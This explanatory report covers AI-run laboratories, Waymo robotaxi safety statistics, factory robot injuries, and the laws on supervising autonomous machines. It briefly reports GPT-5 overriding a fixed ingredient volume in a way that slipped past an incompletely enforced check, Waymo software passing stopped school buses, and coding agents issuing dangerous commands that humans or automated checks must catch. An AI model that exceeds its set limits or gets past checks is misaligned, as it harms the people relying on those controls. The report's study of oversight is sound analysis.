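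Wu and colleagues compared the quality of the results with that of human work. In a test for particular genetic sequences, AutoDNA and a person working by hand agreed on which of eight samples were positive. When the agents adjusted a method of building DNA strands, each step succeeded 97.7% of the time on average, about as often as in a procedure experts had published.

In the longest run, AutoDNA encoded a 46-byte quotation in 78 short DNA strands, read them back and recovered the text exactly. This took 162.9 hours and 9,365 instrument steps, and people intervened only to replenish reagents. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (Nakamura, 2026) gives 11,382 operations for the published version. One person working a 40-hour week could be present for only about a quarter of such a run, although ordinary laboratories also leave some instruments running overnight.

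OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran a larger number of experiments, in which GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a fluorescent protein without living cells and Ginkgo's robots mixed and measured them. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 reactions on 580 plates over six rounds. The scientific paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues), reports 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates for the six rounds and gives the larger numbers as totals for six months.

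The best mixture produced protein at $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 of the best published recipe, which came from another laboratory. That comparison does not show what Ginkgo's own scientists could have achieved in six months with the same robots. People also contributed to the gain. After the third round they switched to a different DNA template and improved the cell extract, then gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis software and the paper containing the published recipe. Costs fell sharply in the next round, but the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. Staff obtained the $422 figure by testing the mixture by hand in small tubes, because the reactions produce more protein there than in the robots' plates.

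Neither experiment measured safety. The researchers recorded speed, yield, cost and accuracy, but did not compare accidents, damage or near misses with and without supervision. The closest evidence on safety is about flawed designs. Before each run, Ginkgo's software checked that GPT-5's design used permitted reagents and volumes. GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the researchers needed because some would fail this check. After the runs, staff found fundamental flaws in two of the 480 plates. On one, GPT-5 had overridden the fixed volume of an ingredient to make room for others, and the mixture exceeded the 20-microlitre limit. On the other, a conversion error left the wells with only two sugars.

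Two flaws in 480 plates is a low rate, but the first exposed a limit that the software did not fully enforce, and staff later corrected the check. The mistake wasted one plate of tiny samples, whereas a similar gap in a check on a heated reactor could injure someone. Ginkgo had also reduced the risk by having its own staff write all the robot instructions, so GPT-5 chose only the contents of each well.

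High output can also be misleading if the results don't hold up. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory whose researchers reported in 2023 that it had made dozens of new materials within days. They corrected the paper after outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. A laboratory that counts experiments per week should therefore also count how many results survive checking, and the people who check them may become the next bottleneck.

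### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

Robotaxis can greatly reduce the hours people spend supervising. Waymo's cars drove about 4 million miles a week in early 2026. If they averaged 20 mph (an invented figure), safety drivers would have worked about 200,000 hours a week, about 17 times the 11,760 hours for the remote assistants on duty. This comparison leaves out the people who clean, charge and retrieve the cars.

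Safety evidence comes mainly from comparisons with ordinary human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of driverless and human crashes, summarises two peer-reviewed studies by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. The table lists these studies first, then an insurance study described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) and two of Waymo's own updates.

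| Source | Driverless miles | Human baseline | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Crash rates from earlier research | 80% for any reported injury, 55% for police-reported crashes |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Human crash benchmarks | 85% for suspected serious injury |
| Insurance study | 25.3 million | Claims for all drivers | 88% for property damage, 92% for injury |
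| Insurance study | 25.3 million | Claims for drivers of the newest cars | 86% for property damage, 90% for injury |
| Waymo, to March 2026 | Over 220 million | Drivers in the same areas and period | 94% for serious or fatal injury, 82% for any reported injury |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271 million | Average drivers over the same distance and areas | 95% for serious injury or worse, 82% for airbag deployment |

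The 85% figure for serious injuries comes from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, which also gives reductions of 96% for intersection crashes and 92% for pedestrian crashes. The newer figures in the last two rows come from Waymo (2026) and its online safety data, and include crashes regardless of fault.

The percentages for serious injuries are based on very few crashes. In the June data, a 95% reduction means 55 fewer crashes, so about 58 would be expected at the human benchmark rate, and Waymo's cars had about three. If the benchmark is exact, random variation in a count of three puts the 95% confidence interval for the reduction at about 85% to 99%. For airbag crashes, the same method gives about 78 crashes where 435 would be expected, and an interval of 78% to 86%.

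The peer-reviewed figure for serious injuries is much less certain. At the same benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 12 such crashes in 56.7 million miles, so an 85% reduction means about two. That count is compatible with any reduction from roughly 40% to 98%. Even a 40% reduction would be a substantial improvement, and the later data make one that small look unlikely.

### Company authorship, easier roads and remote help

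Waymo was involved in most of this research, which gives critics a reason to be cautious. However, the studies passed peer review, the reinsurer Swiss Re worked on the insurance research, and Waymo must report crashes to federal regulators (Quartz, 2026). Outsiders can therefore check many of the crashes, but they depend on Waymo for the number of miles. If there were no real reduction in crashes, Waymo would have to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to show an 82% reduction. Its reported distance for the spring of 2026 averages roughly 140 miles a day for each of about 4,000 cars, which is plausible for a taxi. Errors in classifying crashes or choosing the benchmark are a more realistic concern.

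One such error arises because human drivers often do not report minor crashes, while robotaxi companies must report many of them. This makes human drivers look safer than they are. The 7.1-million-mile study corrected for this, and its result depends on the size of the correction. Serious injuries are less likely to go unreported, so comparisons based on them depend less on the correction, but they involve fewer crashes.

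Quartz also reports analysts' objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Waymo replies that its benchmark covers human drivers in the same areas, and its safety data hub uses human crash rates for surface streets. This accounts for the difference between city streets and country roads, but accounts less well for choices about when to drive, since Waymo can suspend service during a flood or power cut while human drivers stay on the road. A benchmark for surface streets also gives no evidence about freeways, where California has barred the company's driverless cars.

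Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car, and newer cars have better brakes and warning systems. In the insurance study, Waymo's rate of injury claims was 8% of the rate for all drivers and 10% of the rate for drivers of the newest cars, so the newest cars had roughly 20% fewer injury claims than average. That difference accounts for only a small part of Waymo's 92% reduction.

Remote assistance is a more serious problem for judging how safe the software is without people. Waymo does not disclose how often its assistants change what a car does. Its crash totals include every trip, with or without help, so they measure the safety of the service that passengers use. But they do not show what would happen if Waymo halved the number of assistants, and they leave out harms that involve no crash, such as passing a stopped school bus or blocking an ambulance.

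### Why deaths are hard to compare

Fatal crashes are so rare that a safe record can be due to luck. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, calculated how many miles driverless cars would need to travel without a death to show that they were safer than people. They used the US rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had exactly this rate, *r*, the chance of no deaths in *N* miles would be e^(−*rN*). Setting that chance at 5% gives

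*N* = ln 20 ÷ *r* = 2.996 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million ≈ 275 million miles

If the cars drive 275 million miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that their death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo's listed mileages for its five areas total about 271 million by the end of June 2026. The fleet was then driving roughly 50 million miles a quarter, so it probably passed 275 million in early July.

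However, Waymo's record does not meet the condition of no deaths if every crash involving its cars is included. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Excluding the crash because the Waymo was standing still would be reasonable only if the human rate also excluded crashes that drivers could not have prevented.

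Cars that are safer than human drivers but not perfect need many more miles to show it. If their true death rate were half the human rate, it would take about 1.1 billion miles, with typically six deaths, before the results would usually be clear enough to show that they were safer. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo would need more than four years to get from June's total to 1.1 billion miles, and its software would change many times during that period.

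The national rate is also a poor baseline for a city taxi because it includes rural roads and motorways, where crashes happen at higher speeds. Serious injuries are a better measure for now, because they are more common than deaths and can be compared with the rate on the same city streets.

### Injuries and output in factories

US records of robot deaths cover a much longer period. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Larry Layne of the US workplace health institute NIOSH found 41 deaths in 26 years. Fixed robots were involved in 83% of the deaths, and in 78% the robot hit the worker while moving under its own power, often during maintenance. The deaths in Goseong and Alabama followed the same pattern, since one victim was inspecting a robot and the other was clearing a fault.

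*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents among the severe injuries that employers reported to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 27, mainly broken legs and feet. Employers have to report only the most serious injuries, such as amputations and those that need a hospital stay, so the true number of injuries is higher.

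Fewer than two deaths a year is a small number for a country with hundreds of thousands of industrial robots. But many of those robots work behind fences, and the records do not show how many hours people spent within reach of them. Without that information, nobody can calculate whether the risk per hour near a robot has fallen, or whether factories that run without staff have fewer injuries than others.

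Judging by the tasks involved, injuries would probably fall more slowly than the number of people present. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plant has 10,000 entries into its robot cells a year, and that 1,000 of them are for repairs, which are ten times as dangerous as the rest. Counting each routine entry as one unit of risk, the total is 19,000 units. Automating all the routine entries would remove 90% of the entries but only 9,000 units, or about 47% of the risk. The average remaining entry would be more than five times as dangerous as the average entry before. Lockout therefore matters more in a plant with few staff, although total injuries should still fall.

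There is little published evidence on output from unstaffed factories. A plant that runs for all 168 hours of a week instead of 40 could produce at most 4.2 times as much, and only if its machines never jammed, wore out or ran short of parts. A fair measurement would compare the same production line with and without night staff and count both good and faulty parts.

Bricher and Müller's screw-tightening experiment is closer to a controlled comparison because only the sensing changed, while the arm and the job stayed the same. Their times work out to about 103 jobs an hour at the lowest speed, 133 with a laser scanner and 157 with the best camera method, so better sensing raised output by about half under the same contact limits. But part of that gain depended on uncertified camera software. A person was working beside the robot, so the experiment does not measure how much it would produce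 unstaffed.

### Separating enforcement from the absence of people

A machine with no supervisor may have a good safety record because of its enforced limits. Other possible reasons are that its planner rarely makes dangerous mistakes, that it works where few people could be hurt, or that it depends on remote staff whom the company does not count as supervisors. The reason affects how the record will hold up when conditions change. If the reason is the planner, for example, the good record may not survive a change of model, just as the first agent's caution at Exin did not.

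Comparing an old arrangement with a new one can give the wrong answer about the effect of reducing supervision. In Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, people refused 13.6% of dangerous commands and an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. If people and the check make independent mistakes, then of 1,000 dangerous commands, 864 would get through with people alone, 110 with the check alone, and about 95 with both.

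| | With a person approving | With nobody approving |
|---|---|---|
| No automated check | 864 | 1,000 |
| Automated check | 95 | 110 |

If a company replaced its reviewers with the check, the number of dangerous commands getting through would fall from 864 to 110, or by 87%. The check accounts for all of that improvement. With both the check and the reviewers, only 95 would get through, so removing the reviewers lets through 15 more. Whether stopping those 15 justifies the cost of reviewers depends on what the commands could destroy. A company that measured only the 864 and the 110 would miss this difference and might conclude that the work is safer without people.

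Most of the available studies have this problem. The Waymo comparisons change the driver, the sensors, the software and the age of the car at once, and add a remote assistant. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* also describes a study by Chen and Shladover (2024) that came closer to isolating the effect of supervision by including supervised and driverless cars in San Francisco, along with Uber's human drivers. But a company chooses when to remove the safety driver, and it should do so only after the software has improved. Driverless cars could then have fewer crashes than supervised ones even if safety drivers prevent crashes.

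Records of blocked commands would help show whether the limits or the planner prevented damage. If a laboratory's enforcement software blocked 50 settings in a year that would have damaged equipment, the limits mattered. If it blocked none, the planner avoided damage without them that year, and the limits remain untested unless staff deliberately send bad commands, as the researchers at Carnegie Mellon did with their six faults. An accident record provides similar evidence about the Therac-20's separate circuits.

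The direct test would keep the machine, the task and the limits the same and randomly assign a supervisor to some runs. Suppose a laboratory expects a near miss in 1% of supervised runs and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2% without supervision. By a standard formula, it would need about 2,300 runs of each kind. That is too many for a laboratory that runs one long experiment a night, but feasible for one like Ginkgo's if it treats each short robot job as a run. Robotaxi companies would need far more trips because serious crashes are much rarer. They could get an answer sooner by randomly assigning safety drivers to some of the cars running the same software and counting how often those drivers have to intervene.

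## Legal duties of makers, operators and supervisors

Companies have legal duties that apply before anyone is hurt. These cover who sets a machine's limits, who checks them, who supervises the machine and what must happen when its software changes. Companies can still remove supervisors without first running a randomised trial. The duties differ for a factory robot, a robotaxi and a laboratory instrument, and several of the most relevant rules are not yet in force.

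### Limits on machinery in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Older guides may give 14 January, because a July 2023 correction moved the regulation's dates by six days, as IBF Solutions explains. The regulation covers most machines with powered moving parts, including robot arms and driverless warehouse trucks. It excludes cars and lorries that fall under EU vehicle approval.

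Most of the duties fall on the manufacturer. Before selling a machine or putting it into service, the manufacturer must assess its risks, set the limits of its safety functions, document the design and show that the machine meets the safety requirements. The risk assessment must cover software updates the manufacturer foresees, any learning it intends the machine to do, and misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". Ajin's workers skipped a lockout that took a few minutes each time, which is behaviour a manufacturer should be able to predict.

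Anyone who builds machinery for their own use counts as a manufacturer, even if they sell nothing. Several machines arranged and controlled to work as a whole count as one machine. An integrator who joins a robot, a conveyor and a scanner into a working cell therefore normally has a manufacturer's duties for that cell, as does a factory that builds its own cell.

Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. For example, a robot may learn a faster way to stack boxes, but it may not raise its own speed limit near people. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour, its control system must also keep it within a defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time.

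The regulation also covers commands from people who cannot see the machine. The operator must be able to make sure from every control position that nobody is in danger, or the control system must prevent a start while anyone is in danger. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning early enough for people to get out or stop it from starting.

Machines must also keep a log of interventions and new versions of safety software for five years after each upload. Those with self-evolving behaviour must also keep data on their software's safety decisions for a year. These records are meant to show the authorities that the machine complies. A year may be too short in a plant that people rarely enter, because a wrong decision could go unnoticed until after the data has been deleted.

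### Learning software and independent assessors

Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that a third party must assess. Two of them involve AI, one covering safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and the other covering machines with such systems built in. If a third party has already assessed a component that was sold separately, the machine's manufacturer does not need to have it assessed again.

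Conventional safety controllers and sensors that detect people are on a second list. Their makers can avoid outside assessment if they follow suitable harmonised standards, which the EU accepts as a way of meeting the law.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so the status of much AI software is uncertain. The camera software that Bricher and Müller tested had learned to recognise people from images, but a manufacturer could freeze such software before installing it so that it stops learning. The regulation's preamble exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving" from third-party assessment, which arguably covers frozen software.

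However, the same sentence describes exempt software as programmed only to carry out certain automated functions, which suits a simple fixed program better than a trained network. The preamble also justifies stricter treatment by features such as dependence on data and opacity, both of which a frozen network still has. The wider reading fits the danger better, because one of Bricher and Müller's methods failed to detect a person in certain poses, and freezing the software would make that failure permanent. A manufacturer that relies on such software to stop a robot would be wise to have it assessed.

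### Changing a machine after installation

Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine at work, whether physical or digital, takes on the manufacturer's duties for whatever the change affects. For example, a factory might use new software to run a robot faster, and therefore need another laser scanner and a reprogrammed safety controller. If the robot's manufacturer had not planned for this, the factory has to assess the modified robot and declare that it complies. Ordinary repairs do not count as substantial modifications.

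A modification is substantial only if it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and also requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable and strong.

Suppose a factory installs recognition software that misses people in dark clothing. The risk rises, but the factory could argue that the change is not substantial because the remedy is better software rather than another guard. EU workplace law would still require the factory, as an employer, to provide suitable equipment and keep it safe. But it might not have to repeat the manufacturer's assessment, which is the step most likely to reveal the problem.

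The threshold is lower for importers and distributors. They count as manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance, even if the modification does not require new guards.

### Supervising mobile machines

For autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless truck in a warehouse, the regulation defines a supervisor as the person responsible for supervising the machine. Where relevant, the manufacturer must provide a "supervisory function" that lets the supervisor receive information and alerts remotely and give a few orders. The machine must not be able to operate unless this function is active.

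The regulation describes this supervision as "non permanent", so it is more like on-call help than continuous monitoring. It also obliges designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". Both provisions fit the evidence that people's attention declines when little happens.

A supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The machine must still perform its own safety functions while it carries out these commands. Depending on the risk assessment, it must also work in a protected zone, detect people and other obstacles, or both. A truck that a supervisor starts by mistake should therefore not hit anyone.

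Under one requirement, the supervisor may give orders only when they can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and when its protective devices are working. This is sensible for starting a machine, but if engineers follow it literally, it would also block a remote stop after a camera failed, when the supervisor might have good reason to send one. Manufacturers can reduce the problem by making the machine stop itself when the supervisor loses the view.

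The rules on supervision set no maximum number of machines per person. They require the information the supervisor receives to give a "complete and accurate view" of the machine's operation and to alert the supervisor to danger. A manufacturer could meet these requirements for each truck and still leave one supervisor with 20 alerts at once, so the warehouse has to work out how many supervisors it needs.

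### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides responsibility for overseeing high-risk AI between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice when it behaves abnormally, override it and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

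Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. These duties do not by themselves prevent the approval fatigue found among users of coding agents.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main duties for high-risk AI. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, lists human oversight among the postponed duties. For listed uses such as screening job applicants, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

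The Omnibus also exempted AI-enabled machinery from most of the AI Act, including Articles 14 and 26, according to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

The new requirements must reflect the part of the AI Act that contains Article 14, on human oversight, along with the Act's articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. A summary by Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) gives a similar list of topics. The Omnibus list omits Article 26, which sets out the duties of organisations that use high-risk AI. Manufacturers will therefore have to design high-risk AI machinery that people can oversee, but the Omnibus does not require the Commission to make factories appoint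 competent people to oversee it.

Workplace law fills part of this gap by requiring employers to train workers and inspect equipment. The AI Act lists software that assigns tasks to workers based on their behaviour as a high-risk use, so a factory that uses it will need a competent person to oversee it from December 2027. But the Act will not require the same oversight for learning software that stops a robot from hitting those workers.

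The Machinery Regulation will apply without the new AI requirements for about 18 months after January 2027. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by a French occupational safety body, notes that the existing safety requirements still apply in full during that time. How much protection the AI requirements add will depend on how the Commission writes them.

### Whether a file of limits is a safety component

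The Next Web suggests that anyone who writes a Model Hardware Standard file limiting a robot arm's speed and angles may have written a regulated safety component. Under the Machinery Regulation, this is possible but unlikely in most cases. A safety component can be digital, but it must meet all of these conditions:

- Its purpose is to perform a safety function.
- Someone places it on the market independently of the machine.
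- Its failure would endanger people.
- The machine can work without it, or with an ordinary component in its place.

Two files with identical numbers can have different legal status if their limits serve different purposes. A cap on a robot arm's speed performs a safety function if it protects the people beside the arm, but not if it only prevents spilled samples.

Most files will not meet the condition of independent sale. A laboratory that writes a file for its own arm does not place it on the market. If the arm's manufacturer supplies the file as part of the arm, the file is not a separate product, although the manufacturer must still assess the arm with its limits. The regulation also covers free supply in the course of a commercial activity.

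A file of numbers also probably doesn't perform any function by itself. The driver reads the file and blocks the command, so it is more likely to count as a safety component. Elsewhere, the regulation mentions "software and data" separately and requires manufacturers to protect both from corruption if they are critical for compliance. A file that falls outside the definition of a safety component can therefore still need protection as part of a machine.

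The Next Web adds that manufacturers in high-risk categories can no longer simply declare their own compliance. This change would not normally affect a limit file, because the file contains fixed numbers that cannot learn, even if an AI agent helped to choose them.

| Invented case | Likely status under the Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|
| A laboratory writes a file to stop its own arm spilling samples | Not a safety component |
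| A manufacturer supplies an arm with built-in limits that protect people | Part of the arm, which the manufacturer must assess as a whole |
| A company sells a separate driver and limit file that keep an arm slow near people | Probably a safety component |
| A company sells software that learns from experience when to slow an arm near people | A safety component that needs third-party assessment |

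The AI Act, as amended by the Omnibus, uses a different definition, under which a component performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. The component does not have to be sold separately. This definition matters only for AI systems, so it would not make a fixed file high-risk.

According to the preamble to the Omnibus, AI intended only for automation or convenience does not perform a safety function. But the definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which Steptoe's summary omits. This part of the definition could cover the agent that sends the commands, because a faulty agent could swing a robot arm into someone even if nobody intended the agent as a safety device. If a separate controller would reliably stop the arm, the developer has a better argument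 that the agent's failure would not endanger anyone.

### Driverless vehicles in Britain and Germany

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the driver's role among several parties. An authorised self-driving entity, typically the manufacturer or software developer, must ensure that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally after it is approved, including after software updates. The government must write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

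A licensed operator must detect and respond to problems on journeys where no one on board could take over. If the vehicle needs someone on board who can take over, the Act calls that person the user-in-charge. The user-in-charge commits no offence if the vehicle speeds or runs a red light while driving itself. They lose this protection if the vehicle signals them to take over and they fail to do so in the time allowed.

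The Act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information. A company that failed to mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian, as Cruise did in California, could face prosecution.

Most of this depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with pilots of taxi and bus services from spring 2026. On that timetable, the main duties do not yet bind companies.

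German law has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas since July 2021. It requires each vehicle to have a technical supervisor, who must be a natural person. When the vehicle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it proposes a manoeuvre and the supervisor decides whether to approve it. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, but must switch off the driving system when the vehicle indicates that this is necessary, respond to signals about its condition, and contact the passengers if it stops in a minimal risk condition.

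The vehicle must refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger people and go to a minimal risk condition instead. Like Waymo's check on remote advice, this rule works only if the vehicle detects the danger. The manufacturer must assess the risks, protect the vehicle's electronics from attack and provide training. The registered keeper, usually the fleet operator, must maintain the vehicle and make sure that someone carries out the supervisor's tasks. The Federal Motor Transport Authority approves the driving system, and the state authorities approve where it may operate. A significant software change can therefore need fresh approval.

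### State permits and federal bills in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect, but companies do not need the agency's approval before installing new driving software. Waymo therefore needed no approval for its August 2025 software release, which led its cars to pass stopped school buses, and NHTSA could act only after the fault had appeared on the road.

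States decide whether driverless vehicles may operate, and some require a permit. California requires the manufacturer to describe its vehicles' operational design domain, the conditions in which they are designed to drive themselves, and to certify that they cannot drive themselves outside it. The manufacturer therefore sets the limit and must provide the software that enforces it. The Department of Motor Vehicles can tighten the limit, as it did for Waymo on freeways. A manufacturer needs further approval to operate in substantially different conditions, such as on a new type of road.

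California also lets emergency officials restrict where cars can go while they are on the road. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, officials can send a company a message marking out an area, such as the streets around a fire, and the company must direct its vehicles to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. The state's 2026 rules also require companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Adequate staffing is therefore partly a legal duty, because a company with too few people on duty during a power cut may miss that deadline.

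Under California law, when police cite a driverless car, the "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" goes to the manufacturer, which must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles. Several notices for the same mistake could reveal a software fault that a single driver's traffic ticket would not. The state also requires companies to train their remote staff.

Other states have their own rules. Texas passed a law in 2025 that requires companies to obtain state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles. A company whose fleet crosses a state border may therefore have different duties in each state, even with the same cars and software.

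Congress has tried for years to create national rules for self-driving vehicles. The House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the Senate did not. A House committee considered a new draft under the same name in January 2026. It would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. In the Senate, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Stay in Your Lane Act in 2025, which would make manufacturers define where their vehicles can operate safely and keep them there. None of these bills had become law by early 2026.

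### Laboratories

Laboratories that let AI agents run their instruments mainly have to follow general workplace safety rules. In the United States, OSHA's laboratory standard requires employers whose staff handle hazardous chemicals to write a chemical hygiene plan that identifies which procedures need the employer's prior approval. A laboratory could use the plan to require approval before an agent runs a new reaction overnight, but the standard leaves that decision to the employer.

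Employers must also protect workers from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. This duty covers a reactor that could explode when staff arrive in the morning, but not an agent that ruins samples or equipment without putting anyone at risk.

Biosafety rules come closer to regulating the experiment itself. Institutions that receive funding from the US National Institutes of Health for research with engineered DNA must follow its guidelines. The scientist in charge is responsible for following them, and a biosafety committee must approve many experiments before they begin. If an agent redesigns an experiment overnight, the new version may fall outside what the committee approved. The laboratory would need to turn the approval into limits on the organisms, sequences and procedures the agent may use. A privately funded company may not have to follow these guidelines.

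In the EU, employers must assess the risks of work with hazardous chemicals and biological agents. The EU's Machinery Regulation may also apply, but it exempts machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". A robot that researchers build for one project may qualify for this exemption, but a mass-produced liquid handler that laboratories use for years probably does not. A heating block with no moving parts is not machinery, so the regulation does not cover it as such.

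A laboratory can also take on a manufacturer's duties by accident. If it connects a robot arm, a liquid handler and a plate reader so that an agent can run them as a whole, it may have built a new machine for its own use. Unless the research exemption applies, the laboratory would then have to assess the combined system, including hazards that none of the instruments creates alone, such as the arm reaching into the liquid handler while the handler is moving.

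The AI Act exempts systems that developers create solely for scientific research. A general-purpose agent such as Claude would not qualify for this exemption, but the Act does not list running laboratory instruments as a high-risk use. None of these laws has a specific rule for instruments run by AI agents, so each laboratory has to decide which actions its agent may take without approval.

### Duties by role

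Most of these duties apply to companies rather than to the people who supervise the machines. Germany is the clearest exception, since its law gives the technical supervisor a list of specific tasks. The table leaves a role blank where the law sets no separate duties for it. California treats the company that holds the permit as the manufacturer, even if it also operates the fleet.

| Law | Maker | Integrator | Operator | Supervisor |
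|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Sets limits, assesses risks and provides logs | Has the maker's duties for the finished installation | Takes on the maker's duties after a substantial modification | May stop or start a mobile machine, or move it to safety |
| EU AI Act, outside machinery | Designs high-risk AI that people can oversee | – | Appoints competent people, monitors the system and keeps logs | Carries out the oversight the operator assigns |
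| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Keeps the vehicle driving safely and legally | – | Detects and responds to problems on journeys without a user-in-charge | A user-in-charge takes over when the vehicle asks |
| German road traffic law | Assesses risks, secures the vehicle and provides training | – | Maintains the vehicle and arranges supervision | Approves manoeuvres, switches off the driving system and contacts passengers |
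| California's vehicle rules | Defines and enforces operating conditions, trains remote staff and answers emergency officials | – | – | Completes the required training |
| US laboratory rules | – | – | Writes a safety plan and decides what needs prior approval | The scientist in charge follows the biosafety guidelines |

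## Who answers for an accident

If a company breaks one of these legal duties, an injured person can hold it responsible. But a machine can hurt someone even when its maker, operator and supervisor have all followed the rules. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone deserves blame in such a case. Courts have the narrower task of deciding who must pay, and sometimes whom to punish.

### Machines that nobody controls

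*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. Control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between actions. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by explaining how the machine will behave. Someone who burns down a house with a candle that works normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

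Sometimes nobody is responsible. In one of Matthias's examples, a technician on Earth steers a rover on Mars, and each signal takes 20 minutes to arrive. If the rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm, the technician is not to blame, and society bears the loss.

Matthias then imagines a rover that steers itself. It photographs the ground, records how hard each stretch was to cross, and uses these records to choose a route. If it falls into a hole, the operator gave no command that caused the fall. The programmer can reply that the learning method was sound and that the rover relied on experience it gathered after landing. His next example is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The maker may be able to prove that average waiting times will improve, but cannot predict what the lift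 will do on a given morning, and any machine that learns by trial and error will inevitably make some mistakes.

Adding a human supervisor doesn't settle who answers for an accident, because companies often use autonomous machines where no expert is available or people are too slow. Matthias concludes that society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a growing responsibility gap.

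His argument is weaker for machines with enforced limits. The lift's maker could add a fixed rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes, whatever the software has learned. The maker couldn't predict which lift would come, but could foresee the longest normal wait and would be responsible for choosing it. Many current machines also don't learn while they work. Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses after the company installed new software, so people at Waymo controlled when the behaviour changed, though they didn't foresee the change.

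### Blame for the nearest person

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) illustrates this with two well-known accidents.

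At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators judged it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they thought the system had too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Less than two weeks later, a newspaper ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but the plant's designers had given them misleading information, and its managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

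In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control. One of them raised the nose when he needed to lower it, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion.

Elish attributes this pattern partly to how autopilots are certified. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When the pilot fails, investigators can find no fault in the autopilot, even if the real problem was handing control to someone who had only been watching.

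Operators do not always take the blame. The public learned of the Therac-25 overdoses only after investigators had spent months looking for the cause, and by then the investigators already considered the manufacturer at fault. Elish suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed just after a highly publicised accident. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea and mainly studied American news coverage, so they do not show how often operators are blamed.

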